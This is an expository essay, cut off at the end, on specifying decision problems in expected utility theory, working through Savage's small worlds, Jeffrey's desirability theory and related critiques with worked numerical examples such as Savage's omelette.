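# Specifying a decision problem: where outcomes, utilities and probabilities come from, and whether they can be given exactly

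## The parts of a decision problem and who supplies them

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how to choose rationally when the results of a choice are uncertain. It applies to small decisions, such as whether to carry an umbrella, and large ones, such as whether a government should pay for a vaccine with rare side effects. To apply it, a person multiplies how good each possible result of an option would be by how likely that result is, adds up the products for each option, and chooses the option with the highest total.

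To follow that instruction, a person needs a list of options and possible results, and numbers for how good and how likely each result is. Specification means drawing up this list and these numbers. It comes before any rule for choosing, and the rule does not settle where the entries come from or whether anyone can ever get them exactly right.

### The terms and the formula

In *The Foundations of Statistics*, the statistician Leonard Savage (1972) divided decision problems into acts, states and outcomes, and most of the field has kept his division. An act is an option the agent can choose. A state is a way the world might be that the agent does not control and that helps determine what an act leads to. An outcome, which Savage called a "consequence", is what results from an act in a state, described in every respect the agent cares about. Savage put no limit on these respects, which can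 include money, health, the good opinion of friends and the will of God. The states must form a partition, meaning that exactly one of them obtains. An act then amounts to a function that pairs each state with an outcome, so two acts that lead to the same outcome in every state count as one.

Two sets of numbers complete the problem. Each state S gets a probability P(S), and each outcome gets a utility u, a number for how good it is to the agent. The expected utility of an act A is

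EU(A) = sum over all states S of P(S) × u(outcome of A in S).

This version uses the same state probabilities for every act, which causes trouble when the choice itself shifts the odds. *Decision Theory FAQ*, co-written by crazy88 (2013), gives the case of stealing a coat. If the states are "charged with theft" and "not charged", the thief is better off in both, since jail with a coat beats jail without one. But stealing raises the chance of a charge. A second version of the formula, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* takes as its basic definition, allows for this by attaching probabilities to outcomes, one act at a time:

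EU(A) = sum over all outcomes o of P(o given A) × u(o).

The two versions agree when the act makes no difference to the probabilities of the states and each act has one definite outcome in each state. Causal and evidential decision theory disagree about how to read "given A" when the two versions differ.

Both formulas leave open what the probabilities and utilities measure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that a probability may stand for the agent's degree of belief, an objective chance, or the degree of belief that the evidence warrants. Bentham took utility to be pleasure, but most decision theorists now take it to measure preference, including preference between gambles. This gives the numbers a definite meaning. Suppose an agent assigns 0 to a ruined breakfast, 8 to a decent one and 10 to an excellent one. The agent is then indifferent between having the decent breakfast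 for certain and taking a gamble with an 80% chance of the excellent one and a 20% chance of the ruined one.

The zero and unit of a utility scale are arbitrary, so doubling every utility and adding seven doesn't change which option is best. But the relative sizes of the gaps between utilities matter, so ranking the outcomes is not enough to fill in the table. In the encyclopedia's example, a walker faces a 60% chance of rain. If getting wet has a utility of 0, carrying the umbrella 5, and walking dry with free hands 10, then taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4. If the utilities are instead 2, 4 and 8, the walker still ranks the outcomes in the same order, but taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 4 and leaving it has 4.4.

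### Savage's omelette

Savage introduced acts, states and outcomes with a kitchen problem, the only example in his book according to *Savage's Omelet* (Jeffrey, 1977). Five good eggs are already in a bowl, and a sixth, which may be rotten, lies beside it. The cook can break the sixth egg into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away unopened. Savage gave the six outcomes in words. The utilities below are illustrative.

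| Act | Sixth egg good | Sixth egg rotten |
|---|---|---|
| Break into bowl | six-egg omelette: 10 | no omelette, five good eggs lost: 0 |
| Break into saucer | six-egg omelette, saucer to wash: 9 | five-egg omelette, saucer to wash: 7 |
| Throw away | five-egg omelette, good egg wasted: 7.5 | five-egg omelette: 8 |

Let the chance of rot be 5%. Then the acts score as follows:

- Bowl: 0.95 × 10 + 0.05 × 0 = 9.5
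- Saucer: 0.95 × 9 + 0.05 × 7 = 8.9
- Throw away: 0.95 × 7.5 + 0.05 × 8 = 7.525

The cook should break the egg straight into the bowl. By the same table, this is the best choice whenever the probability that the egg is rotten is below 12.5%. Breaking it into the saucer is best between 12.5% and 60%, and throwing it away is best above 60%.

The table leaves out the possibility that the sixth egg, unlike the other five, has bacteria on its shell. Suppose that breaking it into the bowl or the saucer therefore brings a 1 in 1,000 chance of an illness that lowers utility by 3,000 units. That figure is less extreme than it looks, since it describes a cook who would rather skip breakfast than eat a six-egg omelette with more than a 1 in 300 risk of illness. The expected loss is 3,000 × 0.001, or 3 units, for both acts that use the egg. The expected utility of using the bowl falls to 6.5, and that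 of using the saucer falls to 5.9. Throwing the egg away stays at 7.525, so it moves from last place to first.

Both calculations use the same rule and the same numbers from the original table, but the second includes more things that might happen. Its result is also sensitive to the size of the risk. At a risk of 1 in 2,000 the bowl would score 8 and again rank first, and few cooks could say which of the two risks they face. The scores also depend slightly on how the danger is worded. If it comes from eating the egg and not from handling it, a rotten egg poses no threat to a cook who discards it, and the scores become 6.65 and 6.05. The ranking stays the same in this case, but one has to redo the calculation to find that out.

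### The judgements behind the table

The cook has three acts because whoever specified the problem listed three. Savage himself noticed that the list was short. If a rotten egg ruins the omelette, the family can have toast or go to a restaurant, so he proposed splitting "break into bowl" into several acts, each with its own plan for what to do in that case. The cook might also be able to test the egg without opening it. If floating it in water revealed rot reliably and without any loss of utility, the cook would get a six-egg omelette when the egg was good and a five-egg omelette when it was rotten. This would score 9.9 on the original utilities, higher than any act in the table. Maximising over a list finds the best act on it, but a better act may have been left off.

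The states depend on a similar decision. Savage considered a cook who does not know whether one rotten egg would spoil a six-egg omelette. He doubled the number of states by combining whether the egg is good or rotten with whether a rotten egg would spoil the omelette, and he thought this method was fully general. The cook can include bacteria in the same way, by combining "good or rotten" with "contaminated or clean". The method handles any doubt the cook can put into words, but a cook who has never heard of food poisoning would not know to add states for contamination.

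Deciding how finely to describe the outcomes is harder. Thoma's *Decision Theory* reports a test from the philosopher James Joyce: a description of an outcome is incomplete if it omits any circumstance that would make the agent like the outcome more or less. Thoma's example is a choice between a year living on a boat and a year at home, tabulated by whether the boat is seaworthy. That table fails Joyce's test because it omits how much money the agent has, and a year afloat is better with enough money than without it. The exact sum matters too, so the table soon needs more cells than anyone could write down.

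Finer description also creates a theoretical problem. Suppose someone prefers b to a, c to b, and a to c. Expected utility theory rules out such a cycle. But Thoma notes that the cycle disappears if the person splits a into "a when the alternative is b" and "a when the alternative is c". If any distinction may count, the theory rules out very little. John Broome's answer was to add requirements of rational indifference, which forbid an agent to care about certain differences. That may be right, but it requires a further judgement that the formula doesn't supply.

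A table that looks complete can also omit something relevant. Richard Bradley discusses how to frame a decision in *Decision Theory* (2014), and his chapter *Decision Problems* works through the purchase of health insurance. The natural table has two states, good health and poor health, and lists only the income and insurance payments under each. But a given income may be worth more to a sick person, who has services to buy, or less, because illness spoils the enjoyment of money. Owning insurance may also change how carefully people look after themselves, which would change the probabilities of the two states. A buyer who relies on the table alone takes a position on both points, probably without noticing.

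When nobody knows how likely the states are, a popular way to assign probabilities is to treat them all as equally likely. The *Decision Theory FAQ* repeats an objection from the philosopher Martin Peterson that the probabilities then depend on how the states are listed. A traveller who knows nothing about the weather and lists "rain" and "no rain" gets a probability of one half for rain, while one who lists "heavy rain", "moderate rain" and "no rain" gets two thirds. In the first version of the umbrella problem, a probability of one half gives taking and leaving the umbrella the same expected utility, 5. At two thirds, the expected utility of leaving it falls to about 3.3, so the second traveller should take it, despite knowing no more about the weather than the first.

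Bradley gives some guidance on choosing among tables. Including more relevant features makes for better decisions but takes more work, so the agent has to trade quality against effort. A feature is relevant if the choice is sensitive to the values one might reasonably give it. Rain is relevant to the umbrella decision, for example, but a dust storm on Mars is not. This is sensible advice for pruning an existing list, but to apply it to the bacteria, the cook must first think of them and attach at least rough numbers, which is most of the work of drawing up the table. *Decision Problems* says that if an agent cannot draw up the table or reach judgements about its entries, the theory is "not false but inapplicable", and adds that this happens quite often.

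### The complaint that the theory starts too late

*testingthewaters's shortform*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, calls decision theories "utterly pointless" on the ground that they avoid the hard part of deciding. Its main example is an entrepreneur choosing between two business plans. An entrepreneur who has a function giving each plan's exact profit can pick the larger number without any theory. The post argues that the difficult work is finding out what the plans would earn, and that this is what planning a business consists of. It also gives the examples of a game show contestant who doesn't know what is behind the doors, and a donor choosing between a familiar homeless shelter and a malaria charity about which the donor knows little.

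One reply pointed out that the post misdescribes decision theory. The theory assigns probabilities to a set of possible outcomes rather than assuming that each option has a known payoff, so it models a good deal of uncertainty. This correction answers the game show objection, since a contestant with no clue about two doors can give each a probability of one half and do the calculation. It also answers the post's charge that decision theory skips the gathering of information. Breaking an egg into a saucer is a way of gathering information, and the omelette table shows both the drawback (a saucer to wash) and the chance of rot at which doing so becomes worthwhile (12.5%).

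If the business plan uses a probability distribution over profits instead of a known profit, the entrepreneur's problem is just as hard, because the distribution has to come from somewhere. It depends on competitors who may not exist yet and on products the entrepreneur has not thought of. *"Do X because decision theory" ~= "Do X because bayes theorem"*, an essay on the same forum, describes a high-stakes negotiation in which the author had time to prepare, a lawyer to consult, and statistical software for turning vague worries into estimates. Even then, the author estimates that game theory accounted for perhaps a tenth of the decision making. That is one person's impression of one negotiation, but the conditions were about as well suited to formal methods as any in ordinary life.

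Another reply to testingthewaters conceded that people seldom decide by calculating, but said the theory is instead meant to describe an upper bound, an ideal from which one can derive more specific principles for humans or predict how idealised agents would behave. Cold Takes' *Bayesian Mindset* similarly says that real people probably do not even act as if they maximised expected utility. It suggests that if a flawless version of oneself would, then with enough effort one might translate any decision into probabilities and values that capture everything at stake.

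This reply has some support in Thoma's distinction between a normative theory, which states what makes a choice rational, and an action-guiding theory, which people can use while choosing. Expected utility theory could succeed as a normative theory but fail as an action-guiding one if most people are bad at the calculation and do better with rules of thumb. So the fact that entrepreneurs do not compute expected utilities is no objection to the ideal. But the reply assumes that each case has a complete and correct table, which the entrepreneur's sketch copies poorly. If there is no such table, entrepreneurs cannot follow the advice to try harder to approach it. Even where there is one, a sketch can be close to it in almost every entry and still yield a different recommendation, as in the omelette example.

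The commenter who corrected the post also agreed with part of it, and named three uncertainties that decision theory does not cover: which outcomes are possible, what utility to assign to each one, and what probability to assign to each one. This list is the most useful part of the exchange, though some of the problems on it are deeper than others.

A cook torn evenly between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 2,000 risk of illness can average the two probabilities. The bowl then scores 7.25, so the cook throws the egg away. But averaging requires another number, the even split, about which the cook may be just as unsure. Other rules need no probabilities. Maximin, for example, picks the act whose worst outcome is least bad. Doubt about utilities is harder to handle because it may be unclear what the right answer would be. If a cook has never been seriously ill, there may not yet be a fact about how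 much they would mind it. The cook can still try several values and see whether the choice changes. If illness lowers utility by 1,000 rather than 3,000, the bowl scores 8.5 and becomes the best choice. None of these methods helps with doubt about which outcomes are possible, because they all work on outcomes already in the table.

### Specification and the choice of a rule

The best-known arguments in decision theory are about rules, which tell an agent what to do with a completed table. The omelette example shows that a dispute about the rule differs from a dispute about the table, even when both concern the same act. Applied to the original table, maximin compares the worst outcomes, which are 0 for the bowl, 7 for the saucer and 7.5 for throwing the egg away, so the cook throws the egg away. Expected utility recommends the same act once the illness is added to the table. A cook who objected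 to the first argument would talk about how much caution is reasonable, while one who objected to the second would talk about bacteria, and no theorem about rules could settle that second dispute.

Settling the dispute between causal and evidential decision theory would not help this cook either. Choosing the bowl does not make the egg any fresher and is no evidence that it is fresh, so both theories give identical scores. *Decision Theory Anti-realism*, another essay from the forum, claims that the subtle differences between ways of understanding a choice do not matter in everyday life. That is roughly right for choices like the cook's, where the act has no bearing on the state. Specification, by contrast, comes up in nearly every real decision but hardly figures in the famous puzzles, which give the payoffs and probabilities in the first few lines.

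People still disagree about whether the table can be filled in exactly, and whether it needs to be. Savage thought that a small model of the world, chosen with judgement, could stand in for the whole. Richard Jeffrey rebuilt the theory so that it does not need completely specified outcomes. A third view holds that decision makers construct the problem, and some of their preferences, as they deliberate, so there is no complete problem beforehand for them to describe. Sceptics argue that expected utility is the wrong tool in a world too large to survey in advance. Some of this disagreement can be tested by asking narrower questions: whether the expected utility sum can include outcomes nobody has thought of, whether any agent could calculate it exactly or to within a known error, and whether the probability of an outcome given an act always has a definite value. AI systems provide another kind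 of evidence, because people now give them some problems with the table filled in and others with no table. How they handle these problems bears on the common assumption that more advanced systems will behave as maximisers of expected utility.

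## Savage's view: a small model can stand in for the whole world

Nobody draws up a complete table, and Savage did not expect anyone to, but he treated one as an ideal. In the ideal case, a person would make only one decision in her life, about how to live. She would consider every policy she could follow from now on, work out where each would lead in every possible state of the universe, and choose one. That policy would already cover what to do if an egg turns out to be rotten. The grand world is the description of the universe she would need to make this decision, and it includes everything she could care about.

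Savage thought the ideal ridiculous if taken literally, since people cannot even plan a picnic or play a game of chess that way. Instead, they isolate small worlds, which are coarse models of the grand world, each made for one decision and small enough for a person to examine before choosing. Savage based his theory's claim to realism on the hope that some of these isolated decisions "recapitulate in microcosm the mechanism of the idealized grand decision".

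This position is more reasonable than it may sound, because Savage's use of the theory doesn't require a complete description of the universe. He compared the theory to logic. Nobody believes everything that follows from their beliefs, such as the correct ten-thousandth digit of pi, yet logic helps people catch contradictions among the beliefs they do hold. Savage wanted to use his postulates in the same way, to check his decisions against one another and to make complicated decisions depend on simpler ones. In principle a larger world does no harm, so a cook who starts with a small world and comes to suspect bacteria can move to one that includes them and apply the theory again. Savage added that everyone has long practice in isolating decisions, and that people largely agree about how to do it.

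### What a small world leaves out

A small world merges states of the grand world without discarding any. For example, if each egg in a dozen may be good or rotten, the dozen has 2^12 = 4,096 possible states. A cook who cares only about the one brown egg can work with two states, and "the brown egg is rotten" then covers 2^11 = 2,048 states of the dozen. In general, each small-world state is a set of grand-world states, and these sets partition the grand world. Some later writing uses the term differently. In *The Probabilistic Foundations of Rational Learning* (2017), a small world is a situation whose structure the agent fully knows. Savage's cook, by contrast, may know very little about the other eleven eggs, since her model merges all their possible states.

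The outcomes of a small world also contain uncertainty that the model leaves out. Savage's example is a man called Jones, who can spend a thousand dollars on a sedan or a convertible, or keep the money. The simplest analysis treats the result of each choice as certain. But the convertible is fragile, and Jones will think it worth having only if he gets the long holiday he hopes for in a warm part of the country. Illness in the family would make him wish he had kept the money, and rapid inflation would make him glad he had not. So "own the convertible" is an outcome in the small world but an act in the grand world, where its results depend on what else happens. Its small-world utility is an average of the utilities of those results.

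Savage thought that most outcomes people treat as sure are like this, and that a truly sure outcome is an idealisation that perhaps nobody can approximate well. *Neo-Bayesian Decision Making with Subjective Models* (Modica, 1991) quotes a letter to the economist Robert Aumann in which Savage conceded that the outcomes he had been describing were not ultimate. He wrote that an ultimate analysis might seem desirable, "but probably it does not exist and certainly threatens ...".

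Savage said he could not formulate a criterion for choosing a small world, and he suspected that the choice was a matter of judgement and experience for which no complete and precise principles exist. This is a large gap, since every application of the theory begins with that choice. He did try to say what a satisfactory small world would be like, "tongue in cheek", by supposing that the grand world was available for comparison. The attempt depends on his representation theorem.

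### What the theorem delivers and what it presupposes

The theorem starts from a person's preferences among acts. Savage imposed seven postulates on them, which come to roughly this:

- She can rank any two acts, and her ranking contains no cycles.
- If two acts have the same outcome in some states, those states make no difference to which act she prefers.
- Her preference between two outcomes is the same whatever event she learns has happened.
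- Which of two events she would rather bet on does not depend on the prize.
- She is not indifferent between all acts.
- The states divide so finely that changing an act's outcome on any one piece, however drastically, never reverses a strict preference.
- If she likes an act at least as much as every outcome of a second act, she likes it at least as much as the second act.

If her preferences satisfy all seven of Savage's postulates, there is exactly one set of probabilities for events, and one utility scale apart from the choice of zero and unit, for which she always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. She doesn't need to have thought about probabilities. If she is indifferent between winning a prize if the egg is rotten and winning the same prize if she draws the one black ball from an urn of twenty, her preferences imply a 5% probability that the egg is rotten.

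This is a strong result, but it yields probabilities and utilities only from a complete set of preferences. Those numbers may also fail to describe what the person thinks, because her preferences could satisfy the postulates and yet be quite disconnected from her real beliefs and desires. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* raises this possibility, although it regards the link with belief and desire as the best explanation of preferences that satisfy the postulates.

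The theory also requires far more preferences than any real decision does. Every assignment of outcomes to states counts as an act, so the omelette problem, with two states and six outcomes, has 6 × 6 = 36 acts, of which the cook can choose only three. One of the other 33 produces a six-egg omelette if the sixth egg is rotten and destroys the five good eggs if it is fine. Ranking all 36 acts means comparing 630 pairs, but the cook's choice involves only three of those pairs. The full requirement is larger still, because the postulate about fine division needs infinitely many states. Combining the condition of the egg with the results of ten coin tosses gives only 2,048 states, but already 6^2048 acts, a number with 1,594 digits.

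A defender can correctly reply that nobody has to compare the acts pair by pair. A cook who writes down six utilities and the chance of rot implicitly ranks all 36 acts, because the formula scores each one. But preferences derived from the numbers cannot justify the numbers. A cook who wonders whether 5% is the right figure can use the theorem to find out what she already thinks, but only if she has settled preferences about bets on the egg.

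The postulates also imply that utility has an upper and a lower bound. Savage was surprised to discover this with Peter Fishburn, and reported it in a footnote to the 1972 edition. The theory therefore doesn't cover an agent who, like Pascal, values salvation infinitely.

### Constant acts and fully described outcomes

Six of the cook's 36 acts have the same outcome in both states. Savage called these constant acts and used them to define preference between outcomes. A person prefers a six-egg omelette to a five-egg one if she prefers the act that yields the six-egg omelette in every state to the act that yields the five-egg one in every state. His proof therefore needs a constant act for every outcome.

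Whether such acts make sense depends on how finely we describe the outcomes. Savage imagined someone who is about to go on a picnic and can afford either a bathing suit or a tennis racket. If the outcomes are owning the suit and owning the racket, she prefers the suit when the picnic is near water and the racket when it isn't. This breaks the postulate that preferences between outcomes stay the same whatever event has happened. Savage answered that she had described the outcomes too coarsely. The real outcomes are experiences, such as a refreshing swim with friends, or sitting on a shadeless beach fiddling with a new racket while the friends swim.

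A coarse description of outcomes makes preferences depend on the state, which violates the postulate. The finer description avoids this by making the state part of the outcome, but then a constant act has to provide a refreshing swim with friends even when the picnic is far from any water. The omelette table has the same problem. One of its outcomes is a five-egg omelette with a good egg wasted, and no act can waste a good sixth egg in the state where the sixth egg is rotten.

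*A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* (Gaifman and Liu, 2017) gives the case of a traveller who chooses to fly to a nearby city and finds at the airport that the airline has cancelled the flight. Arriving by plane at a certain time is an outcome of flying if the plane leaves. Savage's theory also requires an act that brings about this outcome, or one exactly as good, in the state where the flight is cancelled. *Context-dependent Utilities*, also by Gaifman and Liu, calls the transfer of outcomes from one state to another "miraculous" in many cases, including simple ones that Savage offered as natural applications. Some philosophers, including James Joyce, regard such nonsensical acts as the main problem with Savage's theorem.

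Gaifman and Liu object that an agent would have to value physical impossibilities and weigh them on a par with everyday situations. They accept ordinary hypothetical cases, so it does not answer this objection to say that these acts only have to be imaginable and that decision theorists imagine unavailable options all the time. The objection is stronger for some acts than for others. It is easy to say how much one would like a six-egg omelette that appeared by magic, because the magic does not affect its taste. Arriving on a plane that never took off is harder to value, since the traveller would first have to decide what else had changed.

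Gaifman and Liu prove that the theory needs only two constant acts, one of which the agent prefers to the other, instead of one for every outcome. The agent's preferences still yield utilities for every outcome that some act could really produce, and her choices among acts with finitely many outcomes still follow expected utility. They give up the general result for acts with infinitely many outcomes, which matters little for a theory of human decisions. But the agent must still rank a great many combinations, because for any two acts and any event, she must have a preference about the act that matches the first if the event happens and the second if it doesn't.

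Modica keeps the constant acts but denies that they are worth exactly as much as their outcomes. A person who suspects that her model has left something out may doubt whether an act that seems to guarantee an outcome really does so. Modica's axioms pull the value of the act part of the way towards a neutral outcome, one which is worth the same as the act that seems to guarantee it:

value of constant act − value of neutral outcome = a × (value of outcome − value of neutral outcome),

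where a lies between 0 and 1 and can differ from outcome to outcome. If the neutral outcome is worth 5 and a is 0.8, an act that seems to guarantee an outcome worth 10 is worth 9, and one that seems to guarantee an outcome worth 0 is worth 1. Modica reads a as the person's trust in her own model. This needs no grand world, and it puts a number on the suspicion that the model is incomplete. How much trust a given model deserves is a question she has to answer from elsewhere.

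### How a consistent small world can give the wrong probabilities

A small world can be misleading even when every act makes sense. Suppose Jones thinks his holiday has a 50% chance of happening. The convertible is worth 3 more units of utility to him than the sedan if he gets the holiday, and 1 more if he stays at home. Someone offers him lottery tickets, one of which gives him the convertible if the holiday happens and the sedan if it doesn't, while another does the reverse. The table shows how much each ticket adds to the expected utility of getting the sedan in either case.

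| | Holiday | No holiday |
|---|---|---|
| Jones's probability | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Convertible better than sedan by | 3 | 1 |
| Gain from a ticket that pays the convertible only in this state | 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 | 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 |
| Probability that his choices reveal | 0.75 | 0.25 |

The last row comes from comparing the holiday ticket with a spin of a wheel that is unrelated to Jones's life and pays the convertible with probability p. On average the convertible is better by 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 1 = 2, so the wheel is worth an extra 2p. Jones is indifferent between the wheel and the holiday ticket when 2p = 1.5, or p = 0.75. An observer who assumes that the convertible is worth the same extra amount in both states will conclude that Jones gives the holiday a probability of 0.75. Jones will conclude this too, if he works out his beliefs by asking himself how he would bet.

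None of these choices is inconsistent. Jones prefers the convertible in both states, and with only two prizes his preference between bets cannot vary with the prize. Savage called a small world a microcosm if it satisfies the postulates and its probabilities and utilities match those of the grand world. If it satisfies the postulates but its numbers may not match, it is a pseudo-microcosm. He showed that the utilities always match, which he found somewhat surprising, but that the probabilities need not. The revealed probability of an event is

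Q(event) = P(event) × (average gap between the prizes if the event happens) ÷ (average gap overall).

For Jones's holiday this is 0.5 × 3 ÷ 2 = 0.75. Decision theorists call the underlying problem state-dependent utility, meaning that how much better one prize is than another depends on the state.

Savage illustrated the formula with a square. The grand-world states are the points of a square with sides of length 1, all equally likely, and each vertical line through the square is a small-world state. The prizes are zero and multiples of a single quantity h, which can vary from point to point. If h equals the distance from the left edge, for example, it averages 0.75 over the right half of the square and 0.5 over the whole square. The right half has a true probability of 0.5, but its revealed probability is 0.5 × 0.75 ÷ 0.5 = 0.75.

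The wrong numbers don't matter as long as Jones is only choosing between these tickets, because the two distortions cancel. In the small world the convertible is 2 units better than the sedan, and 0.75 × 2 gives the correct gain of 1.5. The distortions no longer cancel when he uses the probability in a different decision. Suppose he can put down a deposit on a villa, which would gain him 4 units if he goes on holiday and lose him 6 if he doesn't. At his true probability of 0.5 the deposit has an expected utility of −1, so he shouldn't pay it, but at 0.75 it has an expected utility of +1.5, so he does.

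Jones might have noticed the problem if he had considered a different prize. Suppose a sedan with a season ticket to the local theatre is better than the sedan alone by 0.5 if he goes away and by 0.75 if he stays. He would rather bet on staying at home when the theatre ticket is the prize, and on the holiday when the convertible is. This breaks the postulate that the prize should not affect which event a person would rather bet on. But the check works only if the ratio of the two gaps differs between the prizes. In Savage's square every prize is a multiple of the same h, so all of them lead to the same wrong answer.

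Savage found that the error cannot arise if the average gap between the prizes is the same whichever small-world event happens. He called this condition unsatisfactory because nobody could verify it "without taking the grand world much too seriously". Two prizes whose value never varied with the state would meet it, but he admitted, after a conversation with Francesco Brambilla, that the idea of such a prize also takes the grand world pretty seriously. Gaifman and Liu's two constant acts do not solve this problem. "The sedan whatever happens" and "the convertible whatever happens" are both possible acts, and Jones prefers one to the other, yet his bets still imply a probability of 0.75.

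Savage thought the danger of being taken in by a pseudo-microcosm was remote, though he saw the lack of a usable test as a reason for caution. His example of a safe case was a lottery with numbered tickets in a drum, since the number drawn doesn't affect how much a person enjoys a car. He was surely right that this case is safe. But people seldom need a theory to find the odds in a fair lottery. They need probabilities for events such as illness, unemployment or war, which also change what money and possessions are worth to them. The health insurance buyer of the previous section is in Jones's position. The danger is common in decisions of that kind, which is a reason to estimate probabilities from evidence as well as from imagined bets.

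### Connecting the small world to a grand world nobody has written down

If nobody can compare a small world with the real grand world, one could instead adopt Joyce's proposed requirement that small-world judgements agree with at least one coherent extension to the grand world. This assumes very little, since nobody has to produce the extension, but it is too weak to help Jones. In one coherent extension the holiday has a probability of 0.5 and the gaps are 3 and 1, while in another it has a probability of 0.75 and the gap is 2 in both states. Both lead to the same choices among tickets, so his preferences fit both. If he has inferred a probability of 0.75 from his own bets, that belief also meets the requirement, because it agrees with the second extension.

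Laskey (2013), in *The Bounded Bayesian*, asks when an agent who keeps replacing one small model with another will end up with the right probabilities. The agent forecasts a long series of events, learning after each forecast whether the event happened. She has a finite set of models but can work with only two at a time. At each step she forecasts with her current model, picks a second one by some search procedure, and keeps whichever is more probable given her initial opinion and all the data so far. For example, a cook might have one model in which 5% of eggs are rotten and another in which 20% are. If she finds 18 rotten eggs in the first hundred, that result is roughly 50,000 times more probable under the second model than under the first.

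Laskey proves that if one of the models is correct, and the search returns to every model infinitely often, the agent's forecasts converge on the correct probabilities. The larger world here is just a weighted mixture of all the models, which the agent would use if she could compute it. Laskey does not assume that the agent has any beliefs about the grand world. Since the forecasts come from data and not from choices between prizes, they are also free of the distortion that misled Jones.

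The conditions are still demanding. The agent must remember all the past data to judge each new model. Laskey considers a forgetful agent who compares models only on data from a trial period of fixed length, and finds that her forecasts do not converge. She keeps returning to bad models, though less often when the trials are longer. If every model is wrong, an agent with full memory can be expected to settle on the one with the best average score, where a forecast's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. That model may still be poor. If none of a cook's models includes bacteria, she will never arrive at one that does. As Laskey says, real forecasters cannot wait forever. The theorem does not show how good the forecasts will be after a hundred eggs, or how good Jones's forecast of a single holiday will be.

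Gyntelberg and Hansen (2004), in *Expected utility theory with "small worlds"*, change the grand world itself. In Savage's theory any two small worlds fit into a larger one, just as one table can cover both rot and bacteria. Gyntelberg and Hansen allow for events that no single small world can contain together. The decision maker creates a small world for each group of related decisions, with ordinary probabilities inside it. A mathematical structure called an event-lattice joins the small worlds without a master list of states, so she doesn't need one enormous table. The theory still assumes that the lattice exists and that the small worlds fit together consistently, and one of its axioms requires that getting an outcome for certain in one small world be as good as getting it for certain in another. Someone who suspects that her small worlds leave out different things has little reason to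 accept that axiom.

Some decision analysts avoid needing a grand world by using several small worlds in parallel. In planning a country's electricity supply, for example, experts may disagree so widely about whether cheap large-scale storage will arrive that they cannot agree on a probability for it. The analysts build one scenario in which it arrives and another in which it never does, and calculate expected utilities within each. To compare the results, they need a common scale, which they can get by having the planners compare uncertain events in every scenario with the same wheel of fortune. Nobody has to claim that the scenarios cover everything that might happen, or say how likely each one is. No participant may believe some of the scenarios are possible, which makes it hard for the planners to say what they would think or want in them. If one plan does best in every scenario, there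 is a good case for choosing it, though it could still turn out badly in a future outside all the scenarios. If a plan built on wind power does best with storage but not without it, the analysts can report both results, but they have no weights for combining them.

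## Jeffrey's view: complete outcomes are not needed

Savage needed a grand world because the outcomes in his formula are supposed to settle everything the agent cares about, and the outcomes of a small world rarely do. Richard Jeffrey dropped this requirement in *The Logic of Decision* (1965). In his theory, the agent can put a value on an outcome however much it leaves open.

### Propositions and the averaging rule

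Jeffrey assigned both probability and value to propositions, such as "it rains", "I take the umbrella" and "I get wet". An act is a proposition that the agent can make true by choosing it. The value of a proposition, which Jeffrey called its desirability, measures how much the agent would welcome the news that it is true, whether or not she can influence it. Michael Titelbaum, in a draft textbook chapter, gives the example of a sports fan who wonders whether to hope that an injured favourite player will play tonight. The news that the player will play would be good if the player has recovered and bad if not, so the fan weighs the two cases by their probabilities.

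The same weighing gives the desirability V of any proposition A. The agent takes a partition and averages over its cells:

V(A) = sum over all cells B of P(B given A) × V(A and B).

Suppose a woman is thinking of taking a job in another city. She sees a 0.7 chance that she will like the work, in which case the move is worth 10, and a 0.3 chance that she won't, in which case it is worth −5. The move is then worth 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × (−5) = 5.5. Next she thinks about the commute and splits the first cell in two. There is a 0.5 chance that she likes the work and has a short commute, which is worth 12, and a 0.2 chance that she likes the work and has a long one, which is worth 5. The sum is now 6 + 1 − 1.5, which is again 5.5. If she splits the other cell as well, she gets this table of probabilities and desirabilities, all on the assumption that she moves:

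| | Short commute | Long commute | Either commute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes the work | 0.5, worth 12 | 0.2, worth 5 | 0.7, worth 10 |
| Dislikes the work | 0.1, worth 3 | 0.2, worth −9 | 0.3, worth −5 |
| Either way | 0.6, worth 10.5 | 0.4, worth −2 | 1, worth 5.5 |

She could also have started with the commute and never asked about the work. That gives 0.6 × 10.5 + 0.4 × (−2), which is again 5.5.

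The reason for this agreement is easy to see in the terms used by Ethan Bolker, the mathematician who supplied the theory's main theorem. In his talk *The Logic of Decision* (Bolker 1998), named after Jeffrey's book, he multiplies the desirability of each proposition by its probability. For the four inner cells the products are 6, 1, 0.3 and −1.8, which add up to 5.5 in whatever order or grouping she adds them. The desirability of a group of cells is the sum of its products divided by the group's probability, so a short commute is worth (6 + 0.3) ÷ 0.6 = 10.5.

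Philosophers call this property partition invariance. Joyce (2000), in *Why We Still Need the Logic of Decision*, argues that every reasonable theory of choice must have it, because real-life decisions are small-world decisions. Savage's formula does not have it. Joyce points out that the formula is sure to give the right answer only when outcomes are described finely enough to settle everything the agent cares about.

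### What the agent no longer has to supply

The woman can stop refining wherever her judgement is firm. If she is confident that liking the work and having a short commute is worth 12, she can enter 12 without dividing that cell further, even though it covers a great many possible lives. She can divide the cells she is less sure about more finely, since the rule doesn't require the same level of detail everywhere.

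Jeffrey's agent also doesn't need Savage's constant acts. She ranks only propositions to which she gives a probability above zero, so she never has to value arriving on a cancelled flight. The LessWrong essay *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* points out that she can also include propositions about herself, such as "I will choose the saucer", which have no natural place among Savage's states.

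She also doesn't have to find states unaffected by her choice. Titelbaum retells Jeffrey's example of a dinner guest who doesn't know whether the host will serve chicken or beef. White wine is worth 1 with chicken and −1 with beef, while red is worth 0 with chicken and 1 with beef. The guest is 75% confident that the host will choose the meat to suit the wine. The expected value of bringing white is then 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × (−1) = 0.5, and that of bringing red is 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0 = 0.75, so the guest brings red. To use Savage's theory, the guest would have to replace "chicken" and "beef" with states such as "the host will match whatever I bring".

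The theory is still an idealisation. Bolker's theorem assumes that the agent can rank any two propositions she considers possible. It also assumes that every proposition can be divided into finer ones without end, for instance by how a coin would land. The theory's advantage is that she can judge the value of a coarse proposition directly, without calculating it from the values of finer ones.

### What preferences reveal about beliefs

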